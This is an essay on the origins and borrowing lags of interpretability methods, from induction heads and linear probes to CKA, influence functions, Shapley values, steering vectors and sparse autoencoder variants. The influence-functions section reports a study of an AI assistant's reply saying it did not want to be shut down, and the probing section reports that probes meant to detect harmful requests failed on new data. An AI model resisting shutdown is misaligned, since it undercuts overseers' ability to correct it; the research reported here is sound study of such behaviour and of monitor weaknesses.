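Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, showed that this model can be written as a pair of attention heads, then fitted its four parameters to the attention of heads in 12 language models. For the strongest induction heads, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1.0 for a four-parameter bell curve. Removing the 10% of heads that fitted best made in-context learning worse in most of the models they tested, though they used Olsson's measure of it. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing induction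 heads weakens models' tendency to move on to the next item and makes them worse at reciting lists in order.

The likeness is real but inexact. The memory model matches the version of the circuit that fetches a position, not the one Elhage and colleagues found. It also fits at least one head that isn't normally considered an induction head. Li and colleagues caution that the heads' resemblance to human memory may not be what makes them useful.

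This doesn't make induction heads an import from psychology. Li's team described the connection as new three years after the discovery, so it can't be how the idea reached Anthropic. People who look for a match afterwards can also search every model in every field, so they will often find one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) matches the same circuit to a method that speech-recognition researchers published in 1980 for combining counts of longer and shorter word sequences. If a later match were enough, induction heads would count as an import from both psychology, with a lag of 12 years, and speech recognition, with a lag of 41.

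The comparison is a separate import. Li and colleagues used a model from psychology to measure attention heads, and they cite its source.

### A new object with readable weights

Transformers didn't exist before 2017, so no older field could have described how their attention heads work together. Elhage and colleagues also knew the exact strength and sign of every connection in their models, so they could multiply the weights along a path through two heads to see what it does. By contrast, the nearly complete wiring diagram that biologists published in 1986 for a worm with 302 neurons didn't show how strong each connection was or whether it excited or inhibited.

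Researchers could also simplify the transformer itself. A transformer without feed-forward layers still learns to predict text, whereas a worm bred without half of its types of neuron could not be expected to survive. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) later used an even simpler model and a simplified task. It proved that training in this setting stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of them account for the appearance of an induction head.

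Access to weights wasn't enough by itself, since BERT's weights were public when Kovaleva's team catalogued its attention. Elhage and colleagues differed in wanting to explain a whole model, however small, so they had to ask what each head contributes to the others.

| Part of the work | Label | Source date | First use | Raw lag | Adjusted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits approach | Native, with a borrowed analogy | None | 2020 | None | None |
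| Expansion into paths | Near import or convergent reinvention | 2021 (Dong) | 2021 | 0 years | 0 years |
| Induction heads | Native | None | 2021 | None | None |
| The same, if the idea came from Neural Turing Machines | Near import | 2014 | 2021 | 7 years | 4 years |
| Memory model as a description of heads | Import | 2009 | 2024 | 15 years | 7 years |

Other researchers took up the idea within months. By March 2022, Redwood and Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, had both found induction heads in models of their own choosing. A native advance has no lag by definition, but this one still came four years after the transformer, about as long as it took researchers to apply sparse dictionaries and activation patching to transformers. The adjusted lags of imports may therefore partly reflect how long it took people to start looking inside transformers at all.

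## Linear probes and similarity measures, beside neuroscience and statistics

A linear probe needs only a network's activations and some labelled inputs, whereas finding induction heads took a close reading of a tiny model's weights. Neuroscientists had used nearly the same method to identify stimuli from brain activity for over a decade before anyone probed word vectors, but most of the first probing papers don't cite that work. The history of measures that compare whole representations is better documented, and one of these measures dates back to 1936.

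### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents the difference between singular and plural nouns. She runs nouns through it, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and trains a classifier that answers "plural" whenever

$$w \cdot h + b > 0 .$$

Training adjusts only the probe's $w$ and $b$, and the network's own weights stay fixed. In a made-up example, "dogs" has the activations (2, 1), "dog" has (1, 2), and training gives $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. The scores are 2 and −1, so the probe gets both words right. The researcher then tests the probe on nouns that weren't in the training data.

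High probe accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label. This can provide evidence about how a network arranges information. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. A layer can't add information about the photograph that the layer before it lacked, so the later layers must have put the information into a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but a person would recognize the lion much sooner from the picture.

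Probes can also succeed for less interesting reasons. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit classifier with random, untrained weights, the error still fell from 8% to 2% along the network. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested sentence vectors made by averaging the word vectors. Their classifier, which had a hidden layer and so wasn't linear, picked the right one of eight sentence-length ranges 45 to 65% of the time, against 20% for always guessing the most common range. The average carries information about sentence length because unrelated word vectors partly cancel, so averaging four times as many gives a vector about half as long. The classifier also identified which of two words came first 70% of the time, but it did nearly as well without the sentence vector, since some English words usually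 come before others.

A probe can also test a hypothesis about which algorithm a network uses. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained a small recurrent network on spelled-out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). After reading the 3, a network that solves each bracket separately should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. On sums with nine numbers, the linear probes' readings correlated at 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. The network seems to keep something like a running total, though the match was poor for sums with deeply nested brackets on the right.

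### Decoding the brain

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at pictures of faces, houses, cats, shoes and other things. Researchers had usually looked for the region that responded most to each category. Haxby's team showed that each category also had its own pattern of activity in areas that responded most to something else, as *The PyMVPA BIDS-App* recounts.

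Four years later, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong decoded the orientation of the lines a person was looking at. The result was surprising because a scanner measures blocks of tissue, called voxels. According to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, a typical voxel in the primary visual cortex contains about 40,000 neurons, and one might expect their preferences for different orientations to cancel out. But some voxels slightly favored some orientations, and a linear classifier that combined many voxels could tell which orientation the person saw.

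A linear probe does the same thing with activations in place of voxels and sentences in place of striped patterns. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, compare the two practices and write that the idea "originated in neuroscience" and that several groups later introduced it to the study of artificial networks. By that account the probe is an import, but neuroscientists had themselves borrowed the classifiers from statistics and machine learning. Someone who already trained classifiers probably didn't need the neuroscience to think of training one on a network's activations.

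### What the first probing papers cite

In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov names two 2015 papers as perhaps the first probing studies. In one, *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, gender, tense and other properties from word vectors in seven languages. He wanted a better way to evaluate word vectors and cites no neuroscience. The other is *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, by Gupta, Boleda and colleagues. Two of its four authors worked at the University of Trento's Center for Mind/Brain Sciences, which is only weak evidence of a link to brain decoding.

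The better-known papers that followed are similar. Alain and Bengio start from information theory and name a 2011 study of network layers by Grégoire Montavon and colleagues as their closest predecessor. Neither they nor Adi's team cites work on brain decoding. Hupkes and colleagues cite the vision scientist David Marr, but only for the idea of describing a system by its algorithm.

In one early exception, *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) wrote that their method "resembles that used for decoding human brain activation patterns" in studies of language. The word "resembles" does not establish that the method came from brain decoding, and the same sentence also cites Gupta's paper as a precedent. A year later, Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) opened *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model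 of grounded speech* with brain imaging and remarked that similar techniques often work on neural networks.

At least two of the four groups that Ivanova and colleagues credit with introducing probing show no sign of having taken it from neuroscience. Probing is best described as convergent reinvention, though Ettinger's team may have imported it.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

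Neuroscientists call the main objection to probes "decoding from the retina". Everything a person sees passes through the retina, so a powerful enough classifier could identify objects from retinal activity, but the retina doesn't recognise objects. Ivanova and colleagues report that Kamitani and Tong had already pointed out in 2005 that an unrestricted decoder is hard to interpret. Many neuroscientists kept to linear decoders for this reason, on the theory that the next brain region could read out the information in a similar way.

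Even a linear decoder can mislead, and neuroscientists were still working out what Kamitani and Tong's classifier had detected seventeen years after their celebrated result. Kamitani and Tong assumed that the slight biases in their voxels came from columns, small clusters of neurons that prefer the same orientation. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, tested this against the possibility that preferences vary on a much larger scale across the visual cortex. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, cite another explanation, that decoders mostly pick up how the stripes meet the edge of the picture. They corrected for that and still found a coarse map of orientation.

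Interpretability researchers reached the same worry quickly. In 2017 Hupkes and colleagues warned that a complex probe might infer features that the network doesn't use. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which they gave each word a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. A probe can only do this by memorising, so they defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task} .$$

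A linear probe might score 95% on parts of speech and 60% on random labels, while a probe with a hidden layer scores 96% and 90% (made-up numbers). The second probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 6 points instead of 35, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Belinkov describes a different control, in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property was useless for the task and found that probes could still recover it.

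Little of this debate drew on neuroscience. Belinkov's review of it starts the history of probing in 2015 and doesn't mention brain decoding. Ivanova and colleagues, including Hewitt, who had devised the control tasks, made the comparison in detail only in 2021. Interpretability researchers therefore mostly relearned a lesson that had been in print since 2005. This probably did little harm, because the warnings came within two to four years of the first probes and neuroscientists hadn't settled the matter themselves. J. Brendan Ritchie and colleagues published a critique of brain decoding in 2019, the same year as the control tasks. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes that neuroscientists find out which of their tools work by trying them on artificial networks, where researchers can observe and alter everything.

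Neuroscientists often train encoders, which predict activity from features, alongside decoders, which predict features from activity. This habit did not carry over to AI interpretability, where Ivanova and colleagues found that nearly all probes of artificial networks were decoders. Suppose a decoder can read both the sounds and the grammar of a sentence from one layer, but an encoder given the sounds accounts for 60% of the variance in the activations and one given the grammar accounts for 5%. The layer then mainly represents sounds, which the decoder alone would not show.

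The old worry now matters in practice because developers want to use probes to detect harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes on a small Gemma 3 model were 98.8% accurate on data like their training data, but only 7.5% accurate on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. With a different training set, the accuracy of probes on a larger Gemma model fell from 100% to 16.5%. The researchers suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns, and found that a simple classifier that counts short word sequences performed about as well. Google DeepMind's finding that linear probes beat autoencoder features at this kind of task therefore doesn't mean that a probe has found the concept of harm.

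### Canonical correlation

A probe compares activations with labels someone chose. Comparing two networks is harder, because the seventh neuron in one need not correspond to the seventh neuron in the other, even if the networks differ only in their random starting weights.

Canonical correlation analysis, which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936, avoids having to match neurons. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of activations from two layers, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and shift every column so that it averages zero. The method looks for the weighted sum of neurons in each layer that makes the two sums as correlated as possible:

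$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\ Yb) .$$

It then finds more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of all the correlations can serve as a similarity score.

In 2017, Maithra Raghu and colleagues imported Hotelling's method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), directly into the study of deep networks and kept its name in their version, SVCCA. They first discard the directions in which a layer's activations vary least, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then apply CCA. By comparing layers during training with the same layers in the finished network, they found that early layers reach their final form first. Alain and Bengio point out that SVCCA can also compare a layer with the correct labels, which is close to using a linear probe.

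### From distance matrices to centred kernel alignment

Neuroscientists had a harder matching problem, since they wanted to compare brain scans with electrical recordings, and people with monkeys. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues presented in 2008, compares the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* is a typical example, with 24 objects that make 276 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much the activity differed between the two objects, both in a brain region and in a network layer. They then correlated the two lists of differences. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe the method as a way to test models against brain data.

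In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues at Google introduced centred kernel alignment, or CKA, to the study of neural networks. Its simplest version uses the matrices $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} .$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the first network's activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, so it measures how alike the network makes them. The squared distance between the same two inputs is

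$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij} .$$

The similarities therefore determine the distances, and because the columns of $X$ average zero, the distances also determine the similarities. So CKA and representational similarity analysis with squared distances start from the same information, but they compare the matrices differently. CKA takes a cosine over all the entries, while the older method usually correlates only the off-diagonal entries.

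An example shows how much such choices matter. Suppose two networks each receive four inputs: a small animal, a large animal, a small vehicle and a large vehicle. In the first network, one neuron's activation is 10 for animals and −10 for vehicles, and the other's is 1 for small things and −1 for large ones. The second network has the same two neurons, but the animal/vehicle neuron's activations are 1 and −1, and the size neuron's are 10 and −10.

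| Measure | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Average canonical correlation | 1 | Rescaling the neurons makes the networks identical |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0 | It drops the weak neuron in each network, and the strong ones are unrelated |
| CKA | 0.02 | The strong neurons dominate |
| Correlation of squared distances | −0.48 | Many pairs that are far apart in one network are close in the other |

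Kornblith's team thought that differences in strength should count. They also pointed out that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, canonical correlation can't distinguish it from any other such layer. They trained the same image classifier from different random weights and tried to match each layer to its counterpart. CKA matched 99.3% of layers correctly, while the best variant of canonical correlation matched about 15%.

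"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" cites Kriegeskorte for CKA's similarity matrices and takes the formula from kernel methods, a branch of machine learning. It also notes that the simplest version of CKA equals the RV coefficient, a matrix correlation that Paul Robert and Yves Escoufier published in 1976. CKA was therefore imported through an intermediate field.

But Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had applied the underlying idea to artificial networks in 2000, eight years before Kriegeskorte's paper, so they can't have imported it from there. They compared small trained networks by correlating the distances between their activations, as part of a philosophical dispute over whether two different networks can represent the same thing. *Representational maps in the brain* traces the method to older psychological studies of similarity and to recordings from single neurons.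 Shimon Edelman argued for the method and used it on brain scans in 1998.

CKA gives more weight to strong directions, which is also a weakness. Deleting the weak neuron from the first network in the example leaves the CKA between the original and damaged networks above 0.999, although the damaged network can no longer separate small from large. Frances Ding and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT in 2021. Removing most of the low-variance directions had little effect on CKA but caused a clear loss of information.

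CKA can also be high for unrelated data. Two tables of random numbers, each with 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons, have a CKA of about 0.99. With so many neurons, every input is far more similar to itself than to any other input, so the diagonals dominate both similarity matrices. Representational similarity analysis avoids this when it leaves out the diagonal. By 2020 some of CKA's developers were using a corrected version that sets the diagonal to zero, but in 2024 Alex Murphy and colleagues still warned people who compare networks with brains about the uncorrected version.

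### Labels and lags

| Part of the work | Label | Source date | First use | Raw lag | Adjusted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Convergent reinvention | 2001 (Haxby) | 2015 | 14 years | 14 or 2 years |
| The same, if Ettinger's team took the idea from neuroscience | Import | 2001 | 2016 | 15 years | 15 or 3 years |
| SVCCA | Import | 1936 (Hotelling) | 2017 | 81 years | 28 or 5 years |
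| Representational similarity analysis of language models | Import | 2008 (Kriegeskorte) | 2019 | 11 years | 11 or 2 years |
| CKA, counted from similarity analysis | Import through kernel methods | 2008 | 2019 | 11 years | 11 or 7 years |
| CKA, counted from the RV coefficient | Import through kernel methods | 1976 | 2019 | 43 years | 30 or 7 years |

In the last column, the longer lag starts from the first networks on which anyone could have tried the method, or from the source if that came later. The shorter lag starts from word2vec for probes, the transformer for language models, and the rise of large image classifiers in 2012 for the rest. The fourth row refers to a 2019 paper by Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi, who used Kriegeskorte's method by name to look for syntax in sentence representations. They had co-written the speech study that opened with brain imaging, so it is unusually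 clear how the method reached them. If Laakso and Cottrell's work counts as the first use of distance comparisons, the lag from Edelman's 1998 papers is only two years.

Whether probes count as an import or a reinvention affects the tally much more than the timing. Either way, researchers were probing word and sentence vectors within about three years of word2vec. The method spread quickly, with two independent groups using it in 2015 and several more in 2016, most of which evidently didn't need neuroscience to arrive at it.

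## Influence functions, Shapley values, steering vectors and later autoencoders

The first probing papers don't make clear whether their method came from neuroscience. The origins of influence functions and Shapley values are much clearer, because the researchers who brought them to machine learning named their sources, as did most of the people who have modified the sparse autoencoder since 2024. The sources range from a 1953 theorem about games to a 2022 paper on image representations, so these cases can help show whether ideas take longer to arrive from distant fields.

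### Influence functions

In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel described how much a single observation can distort an estimate. *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions* (2018) explains that statisticians first used influence functions to compare estimators on data with outliers. For example, the measurements 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 have a mean of 6 and a median of 4. Changing the 16 to 1,600 raises the mean to about 323 but leaves the median at 4. A single observation can shift the mean by any amount, but its effect on the median is limited.

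Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this to trained models. They asked how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the example, but that takes a new training run for every example. They estimated the result instead:

$$\text{change in test loss from removing } z \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z) .$$

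Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\nabla L(z)$ is the slope of the loss on example $z$ with respect to the model's parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If the result is positive, removing the example would make the prediction worse.

The mean is a simple test case. It minimises the average of $\tfrac12 (z - \theta)^2$, so $H$ is 1 and the slope at the outlier is $6 - 16 = -10$. Removing the outlier is then estimated to change the mean by $-10/5 = -2$, to 4. The true mean of the other four numbers is 3.5. The estimate is rough because one example in five is a lot to remove. With 100 measurements, the estimated change would be off by only 1%.

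The difficulty is $H$. A model with a million parameters has a matrix with a trillion entries, and inverting it is out of the question. Koh and Liang never write the matrix down. They need only the product $s = H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the slope at the test example, and they approach it in steps:

$$s_{j} = v + (I - H)\, s_{j-1}, \qquad s_0 = v .$$

If $H$ were the number 0.5 and $v$ were 1, the steps would give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer, 2. Each step multiplies $H$ by a vector, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient if done with a method that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994. In 2016, Naman Agarwal and colleagues reduced the computation further by estimating $H$ from one random training example at a time. After these steps, scoring each training example takes only its gradient and a dot product.

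Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a small image classifier with 2,616 parameters. Its training hadn't converged, which breaks the theory's assumptions, but the predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86. They also trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children from the data, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made mistakes about other children. For one such mistake, the four children had 30 to 40 times the estimated influence of any other patient.

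In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) call influence functions a classical technique "imported into deep learning by Koh and Liang". The description is right, though Koh and Liang credit the statisticians Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg rather than Hampel. Some machine learning researchers had been using influence functions since 2004, but to study the robustness of kernel methods and speed up their testing.

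Grosse's team scaled the method from models with 300 million parameters to language models with 52 billion. They approximated $H$ with EK-FAC, which grew out of a technique for speeding up training that Grosse and James Martens published in 2015, so Grosse was applying his own idea to a different part of machine learning. In one test, the team looked for the training text behind an AI assistant's reply that it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks why its crew must leave. But influence fell to almost zero when the team reversed the order of key phrases in a training text.

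A high score doesn't guarantee that a passage taught the model the thing in question. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training one model with all the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and one without them. This confirmed that the model had learned the property from those sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions pointed to them. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but didn't always have the property. Sindlinger and colleagues also report that in earlier studies, BM25, a keyword-search formula from 1994, was better at finding the training text that stated a fact.

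### Shapley values

In a 1953 paper, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players who earn something together to divide it. Each player receives the average amount they add to the group's earnings when they join, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. He proved that this is the only division that meets a few fairness conditions, such as that the shares add up to the total and that a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

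One can explain a prediction by treating the parts of the input as players in a game and the model's score as their earnings. Suppose a model that rates sentiment gives "good" a score of 3, "very good" 5, "not good" −3 and "not very good" −1. Without "good", the score is 0.

| Order of joining | "not" adds | "very" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good, very | 0 | 2 | −3 |
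| very, not, good | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −6 | 0 | 5 |
| good, not, very | −6 | 2 | 3 |
| good, very, not | −6 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The averages add up to −1, the score of the phrase. "Good" scores 3 alone but averages only 1, because it also gives "not" something to reverse.

The number of possible groups doubles with every added word, from 8 for three words to about $10^{30}$ for 100. In 2010 Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko made the calculation practical by averaging over a random sample of orders, and used it to explain the predictions of several kinds of classifier, including neural networks. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, which estimates Shapley values more efficiently with a weighted regression. They showed that six existing explanation methods all express a prediction as a sum of contributions, and that Shapley values are the only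 such contributions with certain desirable properties. SHAP became one of the most widely used explanation tools, though its results depend on what replaces a missing word or pixel.

Shapley values are plainly an import, since Štrumbelj and Kononenko named game theory in their title, but 2010 may not be the year they were first used. In 2004 Alon Keinan and colleagues used them to measure what each element of a neural network contributes, by disabling elements in various combinations. They wanted a better way to analyse lesion experiments, and tested the method on a computer model of a neural circuit and on data from animals. The import therefore came first through neuroscience, and explanations of ordinary classifiers followed six years later.

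### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. In a simple version, a researcher collects the activations for cheerful texts and for gloomy ones, averages each set, and computes

$$v = \bar h_{\text{cheerful}} - \bar h_{\text{gloomy}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v .$$

Anything the two sets share, such as their topic, cancels out. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly to steer the model. Geiger's *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a question about a sister's wedding, which the model can answer with "Wonderful!" or "Horrible."

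Nishant Subramani and colleagues introduced the name "steering vector" in 2022. They used gradient descent to find, for a given sentence, a vector that made GPT-2 reproduce it almost perfectly. They also found that differences between such vectors could change a text's sentiment. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another instead of using optimisation. When they added the difference between "Love" and "Hate" to GPT-2's activations, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

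Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to the arithmetic on word vectors that word2vec made famous in 2013, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In 2015 and 2016, researchers working on image generators added a "smile vector" to a network's internal code for a face and got a smiling face. Turner's team cited both precedents, so steering vectors are a near import. The arithmetic is older. In 1973 David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram in a space of meanings, but the steering researchers used the machine learning versions.

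Steering is easier to demonstrate than to make useful. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, has a language model judge each answer for fluency, for whether it follows the instruction, and for whether it includes the intended concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets zero. Asking the model to mention the concept worked better than every steering method Wu's team tried.

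### Repairs to the sparse autoencoder

The original sparse autoencoder penalises the sum of its coefficients, which makes them too small. If a feature's true strength is 5 and the penalty's weight is 2, the coefficient $a$ that minimises $(5 - a)^2 + 2a$ is 4. Statisticians had known about this bias for years. Ben Wright and Lee Sharkey described it in sparse autoencoders in February 2024, and three remedies appeared within five months.

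Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the gated autoencoder, which decides separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. The sparsity penalty applies only to the decision about whether the feature is active. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to gated linear units, which language-model researchers published in 2017. Rajamanoharan's team reported that the gated autoencoder needed about half as many active features as a standard sparse autoencoder for an equally good reconstruction.

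In June, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty altogether in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. OpenAI used this design for its 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. Large dictionaries tend to have many dead features, which never activate, and in some of the team's tests 90% of features were dead. Better starting weights and an extra training term reduced this to 7% in the largest dictionary.

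Gao and colleagues took the TopK rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which used it to learn features of handwritten digits and small images. Makhzani and Frey had derived the rule by running only the first step of a 2009 signal-processing algorithm. They had also encountered dead features, and avoided them by starting with a large $k$ and lowering it during training. TopK is a near import, since Gao's team credited the machine learning paper, but the rule can be traced back to signal processing.

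In July, the DeepMind team published a third remedy, based on JumpReLU, a function that sets scores below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 1, a score of 5 stays at 5, whereas a penalty would typically have lowered it. N. Benjamin Erichson and colleagues had introduced the function in 2019 to protect image classifiers from adversarial attacks. In tests on a Gemma 2 model, DeepMind's version reconstructed activations at least as well as the gated and TopK designs when all had the same number of active features.

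In work on signal processing in 1994, David Donoho and Iain Johnstone compared "soft" thresholds, which shrink the values they keep, with "hard" thresholds, which leave those values unchanged. JumpReLU is a hard threshold for positive numbers. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends it to negative numbers, which brings it even closer to the 1994 version. Nothing suggests that the DeepMind team started from Donoho and Johnstone's work, so JumpReLU is a near import.

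Another fault, called absorption, occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role. If a dictionary has features for "animal" and "dog", it can use fewer active features by having "dog" represent both, so the "animal" feature stays inactive whenever the animal is a dog. Matryoshka autoencoders prevent this by requiring the first few features to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so a general feature like "animal" has to activate for dogs too. The name and the nesting come from a 2022 method by Aditya Kusupati and colleagues for representations that remain useful when shortened. Noa Nabeshima and a team led by Bart Bussmann independently applied it to autoencoders within days of each other in December 2024.

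### Going back to the 1990s

By 2025 some researchers were looking to the older literature on sparse coding for fixes for sparse autoencoders. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the encoder around Mallat and Zhang's matching pursuit. The algorithm picks the direction that best matches the input, subtracts the part of the input along that direction, and repeats the search on the remainder.

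Matching pursuit corrects the one-pass encoder's mistake in the earlier example, where the input (1.5, 0.87) mixed the first feature at strength 2 with the second at strength 1. Like that encoder, it initially gives the first feature a strength of 1.5. It then subtracts that feature's contribution, which leaves (0, 0.87). This remainder matches the second feature with a score of 0.75, so the next step finds it. Further steps bring the two strengths towards 2 and 1.

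Costa and colleagues tested their matching pursuit autoencoder on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts. Ordinary and TopK-style autoencoders absorbed the specific concepts into the general ones. The Matryoshka design avoided this but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. Matching pursuit avoided both problems unless the concepts on a level were very similar. The team doesn't claim that its autoencoder is better for every purpose, and warns that an algorithm that always takes the best next step, as matching pursuit does, can miss the best overall solution.

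Autoencoders learn different dictionaries from different random starts. To address this, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) borrowed from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman published in 1994. The method requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of data points, which keeps directions from ending up where there are no data. Real datasets have too many points for this, so the team condensed theirs into 32,000 cluster centres and then allowed small departures from the averages.

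On an image model, the average similarity between matched directions from different runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK autoencoder to 0.93 for the new dictionaries, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Some of that gain may come from the starting point, because the published code starts each direction at one of the fixed cluster centres. In a test with collages of known objects, the new dictionaries also identified the objects more accurately, at about 94% compared with 81% for TopK.

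In the most recent case, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder and finds the coefficients for each input with FISTA, a fast search algorithm from 2009. Across two vision and two language models, this made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six autoencoders, and coefficients 35.9% more consistent. A better search also has to guide the training, because it helps little if the dictionary is poor. When Choi and colleagues added one to a finished autoencoder, the match with the true coefficients rose from 0.83 to 0.98 with a good dictionary, but only from 0.16 to 0.17 with a poor one.

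This returns to the kind of search Yun and colleagues ran in 2021, which later researchers gave up because it was slow. Makhzani and Frey had made the same complaint about sparse coding in 2013, and Barez and colleagues still wrote in November 2026 that running a search for every activation doesn't scale to modern language models. Choi's results suggest that the search is worth the computing time, at least when consistency matters.

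### Distance, computing power and need

| Borrowed idea | Label | Source date | First use | Raw lag | Adjusted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Import | 1953 | 2004 or 2010 | 51 or 57 years | 18 or 24 years |
| Influence functions | Import | 1974 | 2017 | 43 years | 28 or 5 years |
| Matching pursuit as an encoder | Import | 1993 | 2025 | 32 years | 8 years |
| Archetypal analysis | Import | 1994 | 2025 | 31 years | 8 years |
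| FISTA | Import | 2009 | 2021, again in 2026 | 12 years | 4 years |
| TopK | Near import | 2013 (2009 in signal processing) | 2024 | 11 or 15 years | 7 years |
| Steering vectors | Near import | 2013 | 2022 | 9 years | 5 years |
| Gated autoencoders | Near import | 2017 | 2024 | 7 years | 7 years |
| JumpReLU | Near import | 2019 | 2024 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Matryoshka autoencoders | Near import | 2022 | 2024 | 2 years | 2 years |

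The adjusted lag for Shapley values starts from backpropagation in 1986. For influence functions, it starts from early or large image classifiers. For the rest, it starts from the transformer or the source, whichever is later.

Every idea from outside machine learning took longer to reach interpretability than nearly every idea from inside it, but the outside ideas are also older, and an idea from 1953 can't have a short lag in a field that barely existed before 2015. The autoencoder variants help separate the effect of age from that of distance from machine learning, because none of them made sense until people began using sparse autoencoders on language models in 2022. The sources of the gated, TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, matching pursuit and archetypal designs span 29 years, yet all six designs appeared between April 2024 and June 2025. The four designs with sources in machine learning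 came first, and the two with sources outside it followed a few months later. If distance caused that difference, it added less than a year.

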